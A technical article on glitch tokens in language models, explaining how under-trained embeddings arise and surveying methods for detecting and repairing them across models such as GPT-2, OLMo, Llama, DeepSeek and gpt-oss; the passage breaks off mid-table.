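Weight decay doesn't shrink unseen embeddings in every model. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applied no weight decay to embeddings, so unseen ones kept their starting size. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to the weights used in each step, which also leaves unseen embeddings well above zero. When decay applies to the whole embedding table, small embeddings can reveal what was missing from the training data. *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses embeddings to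 identify phrases from adult websites in GPT-5's training data.

The output embedding gets a gradient at every step, because the model scores the whole vocabulary each time. For a token *i* that is not the correct answer, the standard training rule changes its output embedding *wᵢ* by

change in *wᵢ* = −*η* · *pᵢ* · *h*

where *h* is the final hidden state, *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave the token, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A common token gets a push towards *h* whenever it is the right answer. An unseen token is never the right answer, so every push goes the other way.

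Hidden states at different positions have a part in common. Suppose two of them are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the model gives the unseen token the same probability both times. The pushes are then proportional to (−3, −1) and (−3, 1), which add up to (−6, 0), so the parts that differ cancel out and the common part builds up. All unseen tokens therefore drift in a similar direction, away from the average hidden state. This gives them very negative logits, and the pushes weaken as their probabilities approach zero.

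Copying such a token can therefore fail at both input and output. The model can't identify the string from its input embedding, and the output embedding makes the correct token extremely unlikely.

GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output embeddings, so training updates to an unseen token's output embedding also move its input embedding. A commenter on the original post argued that this sharing caused the clusters in GPT-2 and that they might not exist in GPT-3, which the commenter believed had separate tables.

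Early on, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Rumbelow and Watkins that the odd tokens were those that had moved least from their starting values. Watkins replied that they had ruled this out because the tokens appear at all distances from the centre, and mostly far from it in GPT2-xl. But distance from the centre is a poor test of the idea, because training moves even unseen tokens in GPT-2's shared table.

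GPT-J is a better test because it has separate input and output embedding tables. The 28 token embeddings nearest the centre are all between 0.0618 and 0.0643 from it. Embeddings that had shrunk almost to zero would produce this pattern, because each would be about as far from the centre as zero is. Armstrong's suggestion, with weight decay added, therefore looks close to right for GPT-J. GPT-3's embeddings are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

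### Models that share a tokenizer

If missing training data is the cause, two models with the same tokenizer but different data should have different glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo tested this by taking the roughly 2% of each vocabulary that looked least trained and prompting the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed undertrained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

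| Model | Tokenizer built for | Confirmed | " SolidGoldMagikarp" confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 | No |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 | Yes |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 | Yes |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 | Not in the vocabulary |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 | Not in the vocabulary |

GPT-J and Phi-2 both have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2, whose tokenizer they use. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer as GPT-NeoX but was trained on different data, and it has about 18 times as many.

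These models differ in more than their data, and Land and Bartolo had to select GPT-2's candidates by another method because of its shared table. Still, the results for both tokenizers support the same conclusion. Model size has no such consistent effect. The number of confirmed tokens falls from 3,161 in Google's Gemma 2B to 800 in Gemma 7B, but rises from 20 in Llama 2 7B to 32 in Llama 2 70B.

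OLMo's training data is public, which allows a more direct check. Land and Bartolo found that signs of under-training in the model's embeddings correlated closely with how often each token appeared in that data, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

### Were the strings really absent?

OpenAI's models may never have seen these strings at all, though this is less certain. Two of the tokens, " gmaxwell" and " petertodd", are the usernames of Bitcoin developers who know each other. Maxwell, who uses the first, suggested in a comment that Reddit had once been full of automated posts harassing them both. The tokenizer's data might have included these posts, and OpenAI might then have filtered them out before training the models.

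The writer Gwern objected that OpenAI's GPT-2 paper describes only one dataset, with no mention of an earlier, rawer version for the tokenizer, and that it makes sense to fit a tokenizer to the data the model will use. He also pointed out that ChatGPT could describe both men correctly and that plenty of other websites mention "gmaxwell". Maxwell answered that the filter need not have targeted anyone, since removing repetitive spam would have had the same effect. Gwern found this more plausible but still saw little evidence for it.

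Lao Mein's counts give some support to both sides. Most known glitch tokens are rare in this data, but some are not. "EStreamFrame" and "assetsadobe" occur in none of the 20,610 files, and "UCHIJ" occurs in only five. But the Japanese character "ュ" is in 1,338 files, and ".[" is in 20,604. File counts can mislead because a single file may contain many occurrences of a token. "@#&" appears in 25 files, but 3,299 of its occurrences are in one file, in a script for a Minecraft modification. The dataset is also only a recreation of GPT-2's training data, and GPT-3 was trained on more.

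Lao Mein proposes that some common tokens are poorly learned because a token's usefulness in context matters more than its raw frequency. A Japanese word in an English paragraph rarely helps predict the next English word, so a small model may learn to ignore it. When a user asks about that word, the model behaves as if it were missing from the prompt.

Some replies look like this. When a user asked ChatGPT to repeat a sentence containing the token "龍契士", it left the token out. When another request contained "2+5=ertodd", it wrote "2+5=7". But a model that had never seen these tokens might do the same, so we can't tell from the replies which explanation is right.

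The ".[" case may have a more mundane explanation. The vocabulary has a separate token for a quotation mark followed by ".[", so putting the string in quotation marks may have changed which tokens the model received.

There is therefore good evidence that rarity is the main cause, but not that the tokens were completely absent from the training data. Land and Bartolo's results also suggest that GPT-2 had learned something about " SolidGoldMagikarp". Even ChatGPT's "182" may reflect something it learned, since the names from r/counting would have appeared among numbers.

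### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

ChatGPT stopped failing on the original strings in February 2023, but newer models still had glitch tokens. In June 2023, GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". On 26 January 2025, Willison drew attention to the post *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, which tested two recent Chinese models.

The post's author took DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, removed most of those with non-standard characters, and used two differently worded prompts to ask the model to repeat each of the remaining 70,698. The author then sorted the failures by hand, ignoring trivial ones such as added spaces.

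Many of V3's glitch tokens were leftover fragments of longer words. V3 repeated "CHANTABILITY" as "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences, and "reeNode" as "TreeNode". Around a hundred were words from Cebuano and other regional languages, mainly of the Philippines. A few, such as "Kapunoang", seemed to have almost no meaning for the model. V3 omitted them, repeated the previous word in their place, or substituted any word that suited the sentence.

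V3 had clearly learned something about other tokens. It often turned "everydaycalculation" into names of other maths sites or tools, such as "VisualFractions". It linked "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", with temperature and "°C". The author attributes this to the word's frequent use in descriptions of temperature on Cebuano Wikipedia. V3 interpreted " Nameeee" mostly from context, reading "Who is John Nameeee?" as a question about John McCain or John the Baptist.

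R1, a reasoning model built on V3, also sometimes treated a glitch token as the special marker that ends its chain of thought, which cut the reasoning short and made its output confused. At other times, given only the token, it responded as if it had been asked a specific arithmetic question. With "MentionsView", it repeatedly changed its interpretation of the string.

The author also warns that both models sometimes looped endlessly with no glitch token in the conversation, so a loop that follows one of these tokens is weak evidence that the token caused it.

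The search probably missed some tokens. It skipped about 45% of the vocabulary, including most of the Chinese tokens. A commenter noted that many of the skipped entries were normal text that only looked broken in its stored form. Another commenter found that the quotation marks in the prompts made the tokenizer split some strings differently, so the model never received the tokens being tested.

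## Finding the glitch tokens in a model

Rumbelow and Watkins asked a model to repeat all 50,257 of its tokens, then sorted through the failures by hand. Land and Bartolo avoid most of this prompting by first scoring every token using the model's embeddings, since training affects the embeddings of common and unseen tokens differently. They then prompt the model only about the most suspicious 2%.

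### Excluding, scoring and confirming

The first step removes tokens that a prompt cannot test. Land and Bartolo turn each token into text, then tokenize that text. If they get a different ID back, the token is unreachable, meaning no ordinary text produces it. They also set aside tokens that hold only some of a character's bytes. The check for unreachable tokens also showed that Google's Gemma models were splitting up HTML tags that were supposed to be single tokens, and the Gemma team released a fix.

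The second step scores the remaining tokens. If the model has separate tables for input and output, the score is the norm, or length, of the token's input embedding *eᵢ*:

‖*eᵢ*‖ = √(*eᵢ*₁² + *eᵢ*₂² + …)

A small norm is suspicious because weight decay shrinks the embeddings of unseen tokens, though not in models like the first OLMo.

If one table serves for both input and output, Land and Bartolo use direction instead of length, because unseen tokens all drift roughly the same way. They take *n* tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders, and average their output embeddings:

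*u* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *wⱼ*

They then measure the cosine distance between each token's output embedding *wᵢ* and this average:

distance(*i*) = 1 − (*wᵢ* · *u*) / (‖*wᵢ*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The distance is 0 for the same direction, 1 for a right angle and 2 for opposite directions.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and two unused tokens have the output embeddings (−2, 1) and (−4, −1). Their average *u* is (−3, 0), which has length 3. Token A's output embedding is (−2.4, 1), with length 2.6. Its dot product with *u* is 7.2, so its cosine distance from *u* is 1 − 7.2/(2.6 × 3), or about 0.08. The table compares A with an ordinary token, B, and adds the input score that would apply if the model had separate input and output embeddings.

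| Token | Output embedding | Cosine distance from *u* | Input embedding | Input norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2.4, 1) | 0.08 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 |
| B | (3, 4) | 1.60 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |

A stands out on both scores. In some models, including Gemma, all the embeddings share a large component, which could make differences in direction harder to detect. Land and Bartolo tried removing it in two ways. In Gemma 2B, one way raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310 and the other lowered it to 2,889. They found no consistent benefit across models and kept the simpler formula.

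The third step is to test the top 2% of tokens by prompting the model. Land and Bartolo use three prompts that make a normal token very easy to repeat. One describes a device that copies its input and gives about twenty examples, all with the token being tested. Another has an assistant explain that it doesn't know a nonsense word, then asks it about the token. The third just repeats the token many times. The model writes three tokens in response to each prompt, and a candidate is confirmed as a glitch token if its probability stays below 1% at every position in all three responses.

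This test is strict, so a token that causes trouble in ordinary use can still pass after twenty examples. The test can also fail a token that the model has seen many times. The marker that opens each text in AI21 Labs' Jamba was clearly in the training data, but the model gives it a probability of only about one in 100 million, probably because the marker appears only in inputs and the model never has to predict it.

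### What the 2% cut-off misses

To check the cut-off, Land and Bartolo ran the third step on almost the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7. They confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens. Testing only the 993 top-ranked tokens had confirmed 175. (Their main results give 178 for this model; the count varies between 175 and 179 depending on which score picks the candidates.)

The shortlist therefore contained about 92% of the tokens that failed the test, and checking it took a fiftieth of the prompting needed to test every token. Roughly one in six tokens on the shortlist failed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the rest. For OLMo, the cut-off is a good compromise between finding more of these tokens and prompting less.

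A shortlist of 2% of the vocabulary is long enough for OLMo, because only about 0.4% of that model's vocabulary fails the test. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates (83%) failed. Many tokens just below the cut-off would probably fail too, so the figure for Qwen is better read as a minimum.

### Searching by neighbourhood and by uncertainty

Land and Bartolo's scores depend on how the developer applied weight decay, or on having a set of known unused tokens. Later methods try to avoid these requirements.

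GlitchHunter relies on glitch tokens lying close together in embedding space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, collected 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. When they plotted Llama 2's embeddings on a two-dimensional map, most of its glitch tokens were in a few dense areas. GlitchHunter links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method. It then tests 5% of each cluster, keeps the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens, and repeats the process on the remaining tokens until a round removes no more of them.

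On eight open models, GlitchHunter found 63.20% of the glitch tokens, as Li and colleagues define them, and 99.44% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens. The search took under an hour and a half on average, compared with about six hours for testing every token. GlitchHunter's main weakness is that it can miss a glitch token surrounded by normal ones.

GlitchMiner looks for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat a token *t*, supply the start of the answer, and measure the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

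*H*(*t*) = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. The entropy is about 0.06 if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if it gives them 50% each.

Calculating this for every token would be as slow as testing them all. GlitchMiner instead starts from one token *c*, calculates its entropy, and finds the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the embedding so that entropy rises fastest. It uses this to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens:

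*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*c*) + ∇*H*(*c*) · (*eₜ* − *e*_c)

The search tests the eight tokens with the highest estimated entropy, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats. The estimation formula is accurate only over short distances, and the search found far fewer glitch tokens when Wu and colleagues applied it to the whole vocabulary. They confirm a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with three differently worded prompts.

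They compared the three methods by how many glitch tokens each found in its first 1,000 and first 2,000 tries.

| Method | Average found in 1,000 | Average found in 2,000 | Llama 2 7B, found in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchHunter | 41 | 83 | 126 |
| Land and Bartolo's score | 554 | 886 | 186 |
| GlitchMiner | 612 | 980 | 532 |

GlitchMiner's average lead over the simple embedding norm is about 11% after 2,000 tries, and most of it comes from a few models. On Qwen2.5 7B, the norm found slightly more glitch tokens (1,893 against 1,839). On Llama 3.1 8B, the norm was ahead after 1,000 tries and behind after 2,000. A developer who wants a quick check therefore loses little by using the norm.

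Wu and colleagues' result for GlitchHunter is hard to reconcile with its original evaluation. Li and colleagues report that every token it flagged in the chat version of Llama 2 7B was a glitch token, whereas Wu and colleagues confirmed only 126 of 2,000 in the same model. Wu and colleagues' stricter definition must explain part of the gap, and the 99.44% figure probably doesn't hold under other definitions.

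Entropy can also miss glitch tokens, because a model can give a wrong output high probability. For example, ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". If a model makes such a substitution with high probability, its entropy is low, and GlitchMiner would tend to leave that token until late in the search.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) concentrated on the test itself. Their paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of tests inspired by how people learn language. The model has to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. Li and colleagues had already used these three tasks, but GlitchQuiz words them in more ways. A model might copy a token without having learned which letters it contains, so spelling can reveal a gap that repetition misses. Tang, Qi and colleagues reported their findings to nine model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

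### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo typically confirm 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary as glitch tokens. In their later *GlitchPatch* work, Tang and colleagues counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any one of three tasks. By that definition, glitch tokens made up between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary across ten models.

Newer models are not necessarily worse. Four studies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, found between 20 and 6,425 glitch tokens. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reported the highest count. It trained a classifier to recognise glitch tokens from activity inside the model, which first required a full set of labels.

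| What counts as failure | Tokens tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% on three highly repetitive prompts (Land and Bartolo) | 639 | 20 |
| Wrong on all three repetition prompts (GlitchMiner) | 2,000 | 532 |
| Wrong on repetition, spelling or length, after worked examples (GlitchHunter) | All | Roughly 2,000 |
| Wrong on a single repetition prompt (GlitchProber) | All | 6,425 |

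The third count is an estimate from the published detection rates. Land and Bartolo appear to have used the base model, while the others used the chat version, but a difference this large must come mostly from the tests. The single prompt produced three times as many failures as the three tasks together. It contained no examples, while Li and colleagues gave the model three solved examples and the start of its answer. The model must therefore be able to repeat many of the tokens that it fails to repeat without such help.

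Land and Bartolo test only 2% of the vocabulary, so their count cannot exceed 2% of it, even if more tokens would fail.

Tang and colleagues ran every token once at temperature zero and required an exact answer. The table gives the share of the vocabulary that fails in each of the ten models and shows how much each extra task adds.

| Model | Repetition | Repetition or spelling | Any of the three |
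|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.0% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9% | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| Deepseek-vl2 | 8.6% | 12.4% | 15.8% |

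Adding the spelling and length tests roughly doubles the count at most. The repetition test alone still flags 6.8–9.6% of tokens, many times Land and Bartolo's usual figure. The gap therefore comes mainly from how the two studies define failure to repeat a token. Tang and colleagues count a single wrong answer as a failure, while Land and Bartolo count one only if the model assigns the token almost no probability even after many examples.

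### Does miscounting letters show under-training?

Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in these ten models fail only the length task. It is doubtful whether these tokens belong in the count, because a model receives a token as an ID and has to learn its length indirectly. A model may see a word millions of times without having much reason to learn how many letters it has.

Tang and colleagues defend the task by noting that at least 80–88% of the tokens in each vocabulary pass it. A model that couldn't count would fail far more often, so they conclude that the failures depend largely on the particular token. That is reasonable, but a token may cause failures for reasons other than its rarity in the training data. For example, long tokens may be harder to count than short ones.

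The two Llama models offer a better test because they belong to the same family and share a tokenizer. The 70-billion-parameter model has 14% fewer repetition failures than the 8-billion one (10,049 compared with 11,733) and 56% fewer length-only failures (2,390 compared with 5,447). The two drops should be similar if both kinds of failure came from gaps in the training data, so the larger model seems mainly to be better at counting.

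Li and colleagues' examples suggest the same. Llama 2 was off by one on two strings that are common in computer code, giving "Bitmap" seven characters instead of six and "findViewById" eleven instead of twelve. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3-0324 gave the nine-letter "Kapunoang" a length of three, an error that looks much more like the result of a barely learned token. The size of the error might separate the two causes better than a pass-or-fail result.

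Spelling and repetition tests also produce false alarms. GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy", and GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, probably because of its safety training, but both counted as failures. Li and colleagues also found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three common collections of prompts and chatbot conversations. Tokens that common in everyday text are unlikely to be rare in training data, so a definition this broad must include many that the model has seen often.

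A wrong letter count by itself is weak evidence that a token is under-trained. It is more useful to a developer who wants to know which inputs will cause errors, whatever the reason.

### What gpt-oss's embeddings suggest about GPT-5

GPT-5's weights are not public, but it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The 2025 analysis of gpt-oss mentioned earlier therefore measured the norm of every embedding in those models to find tokens worth trying on GPT-5. One of them was the Abkhaz word for "population", which GPT-5 failed to repeat.

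About 936 tokens had very small norms, around 2. They were mostly reserved tokens and single bytes, along with a strange five-byte sequence that may mix two ways of encoding Chinese. Weight decay should produce norms this small for tokens that never appeared in training.

The largest norms were more surprising. Among English tokens, " accordingly" had a norm of 247 and " code" 244, and most of the others near the top were common words or words typical of reasoning about code. Among tokens in other scripts, many of the largest norms, about 195 to 214, belonged to Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. If these phrases were missing from the training data, their norms should have shrunk to around 2 as well. They were also far from the average embedding, unlike the glitch tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found in GPT-J.

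The models were then tested on what they had learned about these tokens. GPT-5 recognised that one token was Chinese and had to do with watching something. It seemed aware of the sexual meaning but played it down. A model can't work this out from an ID it has never seen, so the token must have appeared in training.

To repeat the test on a larger scale, the author asked five OpenAI models to translate each of the roughly 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name its language, four times per model. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. In the published results for 49 tokens, GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 and wrong all four times on 19. The author concluded that OpenAI had trained the models on phrases from adult websites.

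The tokens that the models recognised also tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The correlation between the number of results and the number of correct answers was 0.448, where 1 would mean that the tokens ranked in the same order on both. GitHub hosts spam pages containing these phrases, as well as lists of terms for content filters to block. The author called the correlation weak evidence that some training data came from GitHub, since a phrase that is common there is probably common elsewhere too.

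The correct translations are good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but they don't show that OpenAI collected text from adult websites. A block list or a spam page could have supplied the same words.

The analysis's explanation of the failures, that the unrecognised tokens were unlikely to have been in the training data, is less convincing because these tokens also have high norms. In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, an unseen token's input embedding gets no gradient, so it has no obvious way to grow to a hundred times the size of the unused ones. It seems more likely that these tokens did appear, but too rarely or in text too repetitive for the model to learn what they meant.

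A commenter objected that many things affect an embedding's norm, and that only experiments that vary one factor at a time could show what a given norm means. The commenter also noted that the argument from small norms depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay. The group with norms near 2 fits the usual method well, but the high norms still have no tested explanation. The author suggested that late training on code may have enlarged the embeddings of reasoning words, but that wouldn't explain the lottery spam. The training algorithm is another possible cause, because many such algorithms take larger steps for weights that rarely receive a gradient, so a rare token's embedding could move a long way each time the token appears.

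The output table gives different results. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) scored each token in gpt-oss-120b by adding up the sizes of its output embedding's components along the table's main directions, which roughly measures the embedding's length. The average score was 9.95. Reserved tokens scored lowest, at about 0.63, and a dense group of Chinese lottery spam tokens scored just above them, at about 0.87.

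Similar spam tokens therefore have large input embeddings and small output embeddings, so a high input norm does not mean a model has learned a token well. Searching only for small input norms would have missed these tokens. Miyashita's cut-off flags 9,819 tokens, or 4.88% of the vocabulary. They include a Chinese token that users had already widely reported as a glitch token, but others may be harmless rare words. Miyashita left a systematic check against labelled sets of glitch tokens for future work.

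### Testing a model with closed weights

Without a model's weights, outsiders can't calculate norms or gradients, and many services don't reveal token probabilities either. When neither is available, testers can only choose strings that are likely to be glitch tokens and check whether the model can copy them.

A public tokenizer makes it much easier to choose which tokens to test. Land and Bartolo took tokens that had failed in open models that use GPT-4's tokenizer and tested them on OpenAI's own models. All the models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. Some could not distinguish their wrong answer from the original string, and others fell into repetition. GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer with its own problem tokens, including one Chinese character that seemed to make the model end its reply.

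If the tokenizer is public but no open model shares it, leftover fragments, which are long tokens contained in even longer ones, are a good place to start. Land and Bartolo searched Claude 2's tokenizer for these and found tokens such as "CandidateFaciNum", which is contained in "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of them caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect Claude 3, probably because Anthropic had changed the tokenizer.

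The wording of the request also matters, since a model may tidy up an odd string that it could have copied exactly. Land and Bartolo presented the strings as passwords in Python code and asked the model to put each on its own line without changing it. This gave the model a clear reason to copy them exactly and led to fewer false alarms than other prompts.

The failures can also give clues about a model's origin. Mistral's closed "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This was consistent with other evidence from a leaked early version that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 70B.

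Ready-made tests are less informative because they use a fixed list of strings. The open-source testing tool garak, for example, prompts a model to repeat strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". These were single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but a newer tokenizer may split them into ordinary pieces that any model can copy. A model that passes may still have hundreds of other glitch tokens.

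## Repairing glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are easiest to deal with before training starts, when no weights depend on the vocabulary. A developer can build the tokenizer from the model's own training data and remove entries that rarely appear in it. During training, the developer can vary how text is split into tokens. After training, the only options are to change something inside the model or to change the tokens it receives.

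### Before and during training

Building the tokenizer from the model's own training data helps, as GPT-NeoX's low number of under-trained tokens suggests, but it isn't enough if software cleans the text differently at different stages. Land and Bartolo recommend processing the tokenizer's data, the training data and users' input identically. They found tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly" in Yi 9B, perhaps because a program had mishandled the line breaks before these words. In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and carriage return characters look untrained, although users' text can contain both.

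After building the tokenizer, the developer can run it over the training data, count each token and drop those that hardly occur. Their places in the vocabulary could go to common words, so that texts would take fewer tokens and less compute to process. Fragments need more care because the tokenizer may use them to build longer tokens. For example, it has to form "safeguar" on the way to "safeguard", so deleting the merge would break the longer word. The tokenizer can instead keep the merge but drop the token, splitting any "safeguar" left over at the end into smaller pieces. Land and Bartolo also advise checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, when starting again would lose little training.

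A developer can also make fragments appear more often during training by using BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random so that the same word can split differently each time it appears. In the tiny text with "newest" and "widest", the tokenizer joins "e" and "s", then "es" and "t". If it skips each merge 10% of the time, it makes the first merge but not the second in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of cases, and the model then receives "es" as a separate token. BPE-dropout can't help with a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp" if the training data doesn't contain it. Land and Bartolo found no direct comparisons of the technique on leading models.

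### Repairs inside a finished model

The obvious repair is to train the model further on the tokens it missed, but this can damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 3,000 questions and answers about repeating strings. Its score on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Fan, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned the same model in *GlitchCleaner*, and its score fell only from 46.4% to 42.3%. The damage therefore depends a lot on how the developer trains the model.

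GlitchProber, a repair method that Zhang and colleagues propose, corrects neuron activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. In Llama 2, the activations for glitch tokens differ most from those for normal tokens in the later layers. GlitchProber adjusts activations in layers 19 to 28 of 32 and skips the last few layers because changing them made the repair less effective.

GlitchProber first runs a sample of normal tokens through the model to find neurons that are usually active (activation above 1 for more than 99% of the tokens) and neurons that are usually inactive (activation never above 1). When the prompt contains a known glitch token, it adds a fixed amount to the activations of the usually active neurons and divides those of the usually inactive ones. A simplified version adds 1.5 and divides by 4, so a usually active neuron at 0.4 rises to 1.9 and a usually inactive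 one at 2 falls to 0.5. This version repaired 36.79% of glitch tokens on average. Calculating the added amount and the divisor from each model's activations raised the rate to 50.06%.

A neuron that is active for nearly every normal token carries little information about which token the model received. GlitchProber can therefore remove a disturbance, but it can't supply a missing spelling or meaning. It probably repairs only tokens the model had already partly learned. GlitchProber also needs access to activations during every run, which outsiders have only for open models.

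GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced alongside GlitchQuiz, changes the embedding instead. It mixes the glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, tries different proportions and keeps a mixture only if the model then behaves correctly. This requires permission to change the weights but adds no computation when the model runs. Its weakness may be the choice of neighbours, because an embedding that was never updated in training points in a random direction, and the tokens nearest to it may be unrelated to the string. If the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the edit also changes the token's logit.

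GlitchCleaner trains a small add-on to the feed-forward part of the later layers. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*:

*W*′ = *W* + *λ* · (*α*/*r*) · *AB*

Here *r* is the width of the thin matrices and *α* sets the size of the correction. Fan and colleagues set both to 4. The gate *λ* is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the original model handles all other prompts. In Llama 2 7B, each matrix *W* has about 45 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together have about 60,000. Adding a pair like this to each of two matrices in ten layers increases the model's size by about 0.02%. The developer needs the model's weights to train the add-on, and the serving software has to load it and operate the gate.

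### Splitting the string differently

A repair can also change the model's input instead of the model. The text " cat" can reach a model as one token, as a space followed by "cat", or as separate characters. Models are normally trained only on the tokenizer's standard split, but many can handle the others. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models unusual splits of the questions in 20 benchmarks and measured how much of their normal performance the models kept.

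| Model | Random finer split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some unusual splits even improve accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer normally splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as "1", "000" and "000", the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

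This tolerance comes from instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and responses. A base model given a request split into characters began its answer "I aam glade tio hear tio hear tio hear". Zheng and colleagues found that both base and tuned models treat the unusual split as misspelled text. The base model continues in the same style, while the tuned model has learned to reply fluently whatever the request looks like. Changing the split therefore works better for chat models than for base models. Tolerance also varies between languages, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), so a split that works in English may not work in another language.

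The simplest way to force a different split is to delete the merge rule that produces the glitch token. Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, where "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one. The tokenizer forms "rastructure" as a step in building "Infrastructure". Deleting the rule therefore splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on it.

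Across the vocabulary, deleting these rules fixed 40.73% of the 29,451 glitch tokens, or about 12,000. It also broke 6.48% of the 218,869 normal tokens, or about 14,200, so the glitch rate (the share of the vocabulary made up of glitch tokens) rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. The rate also rose in Llama 3.1 8B, from 17.17% to 18.91%.

Deleting more rules to make the pieces smaller did not solve the problem. On Qwen, going one level deeper fixed 44.23% of glitch tokens, and going two levels deeper fixed 38.61%. On Llama, the middle level performed worst. On both models, the damage to normal tokens grew with every level.

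### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues released in October 2026, avoids the damage by leaving the merge rules in place. The tokenizer runs as usual, and GlitchPatch then replaces the ID of each known glitch token with the IDs of smaller tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" has its own ID, so GlitchPatch leaves it unchanged.

GlitchPatch chooses the smaller tokens once for each model, before anyone uses the repair. It starts by listing the ways to build the glitch token's string from normal tokens. It can use any normal token in the vocabulary, even one the tokenizer would never have produced there. For example, "rastructure" might split into "ra" and "structure", or into "rast", "ruct" and "ure".

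Testing every split would take too long, so GlitchPatch ranks them by a cheaper score. It measures how often the model fails three extra prompts on each piece *v* and on each pair of neighbouring pieces, and calculates

*J* = Σ *f*(*vⱼ*) + 0.5 · Σ *f*(*vⱼ*₋₁, *vⱼ*) + 0.02 · Δ

where *f* is the failure rate and Δ is the number of added tokens. The eight splits with the lowest scores go on to full testing, provided they add no more than eight tokens.

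In the full test, the model has to repeat, spell and count the string correctly on three check prompts, or the split is out. The survivors face twelve more prompts, four for each skill, and GlitchPatch compares the results with those for the original token. The utility of a split is

*U* = *N*_fix / *m* − *κ* · *N*_reg / *m*₊ − *λ* · Δ / *B*

Here *m* is the number of prompts (12), and *m*₊ is how many the model passed with the original token. *N*_fix counts failures that become passes, and *N*_reg counts passes that become failures. By default, *κ* is 2, *λ* is 0.02 and the token budget *B* is 8. The *λ* here penalizes length and is unrelated to GlitchCleaner's gate.

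Suppose the model passes four of the twelve prompts with the original "rastructure" token, and the two splits give these invented results.

| Split | Failures fixed (of 8) | Passes broken (of 4) | Tokens added | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ra + structure | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 − 0 − 0.0025 = 0.581 |
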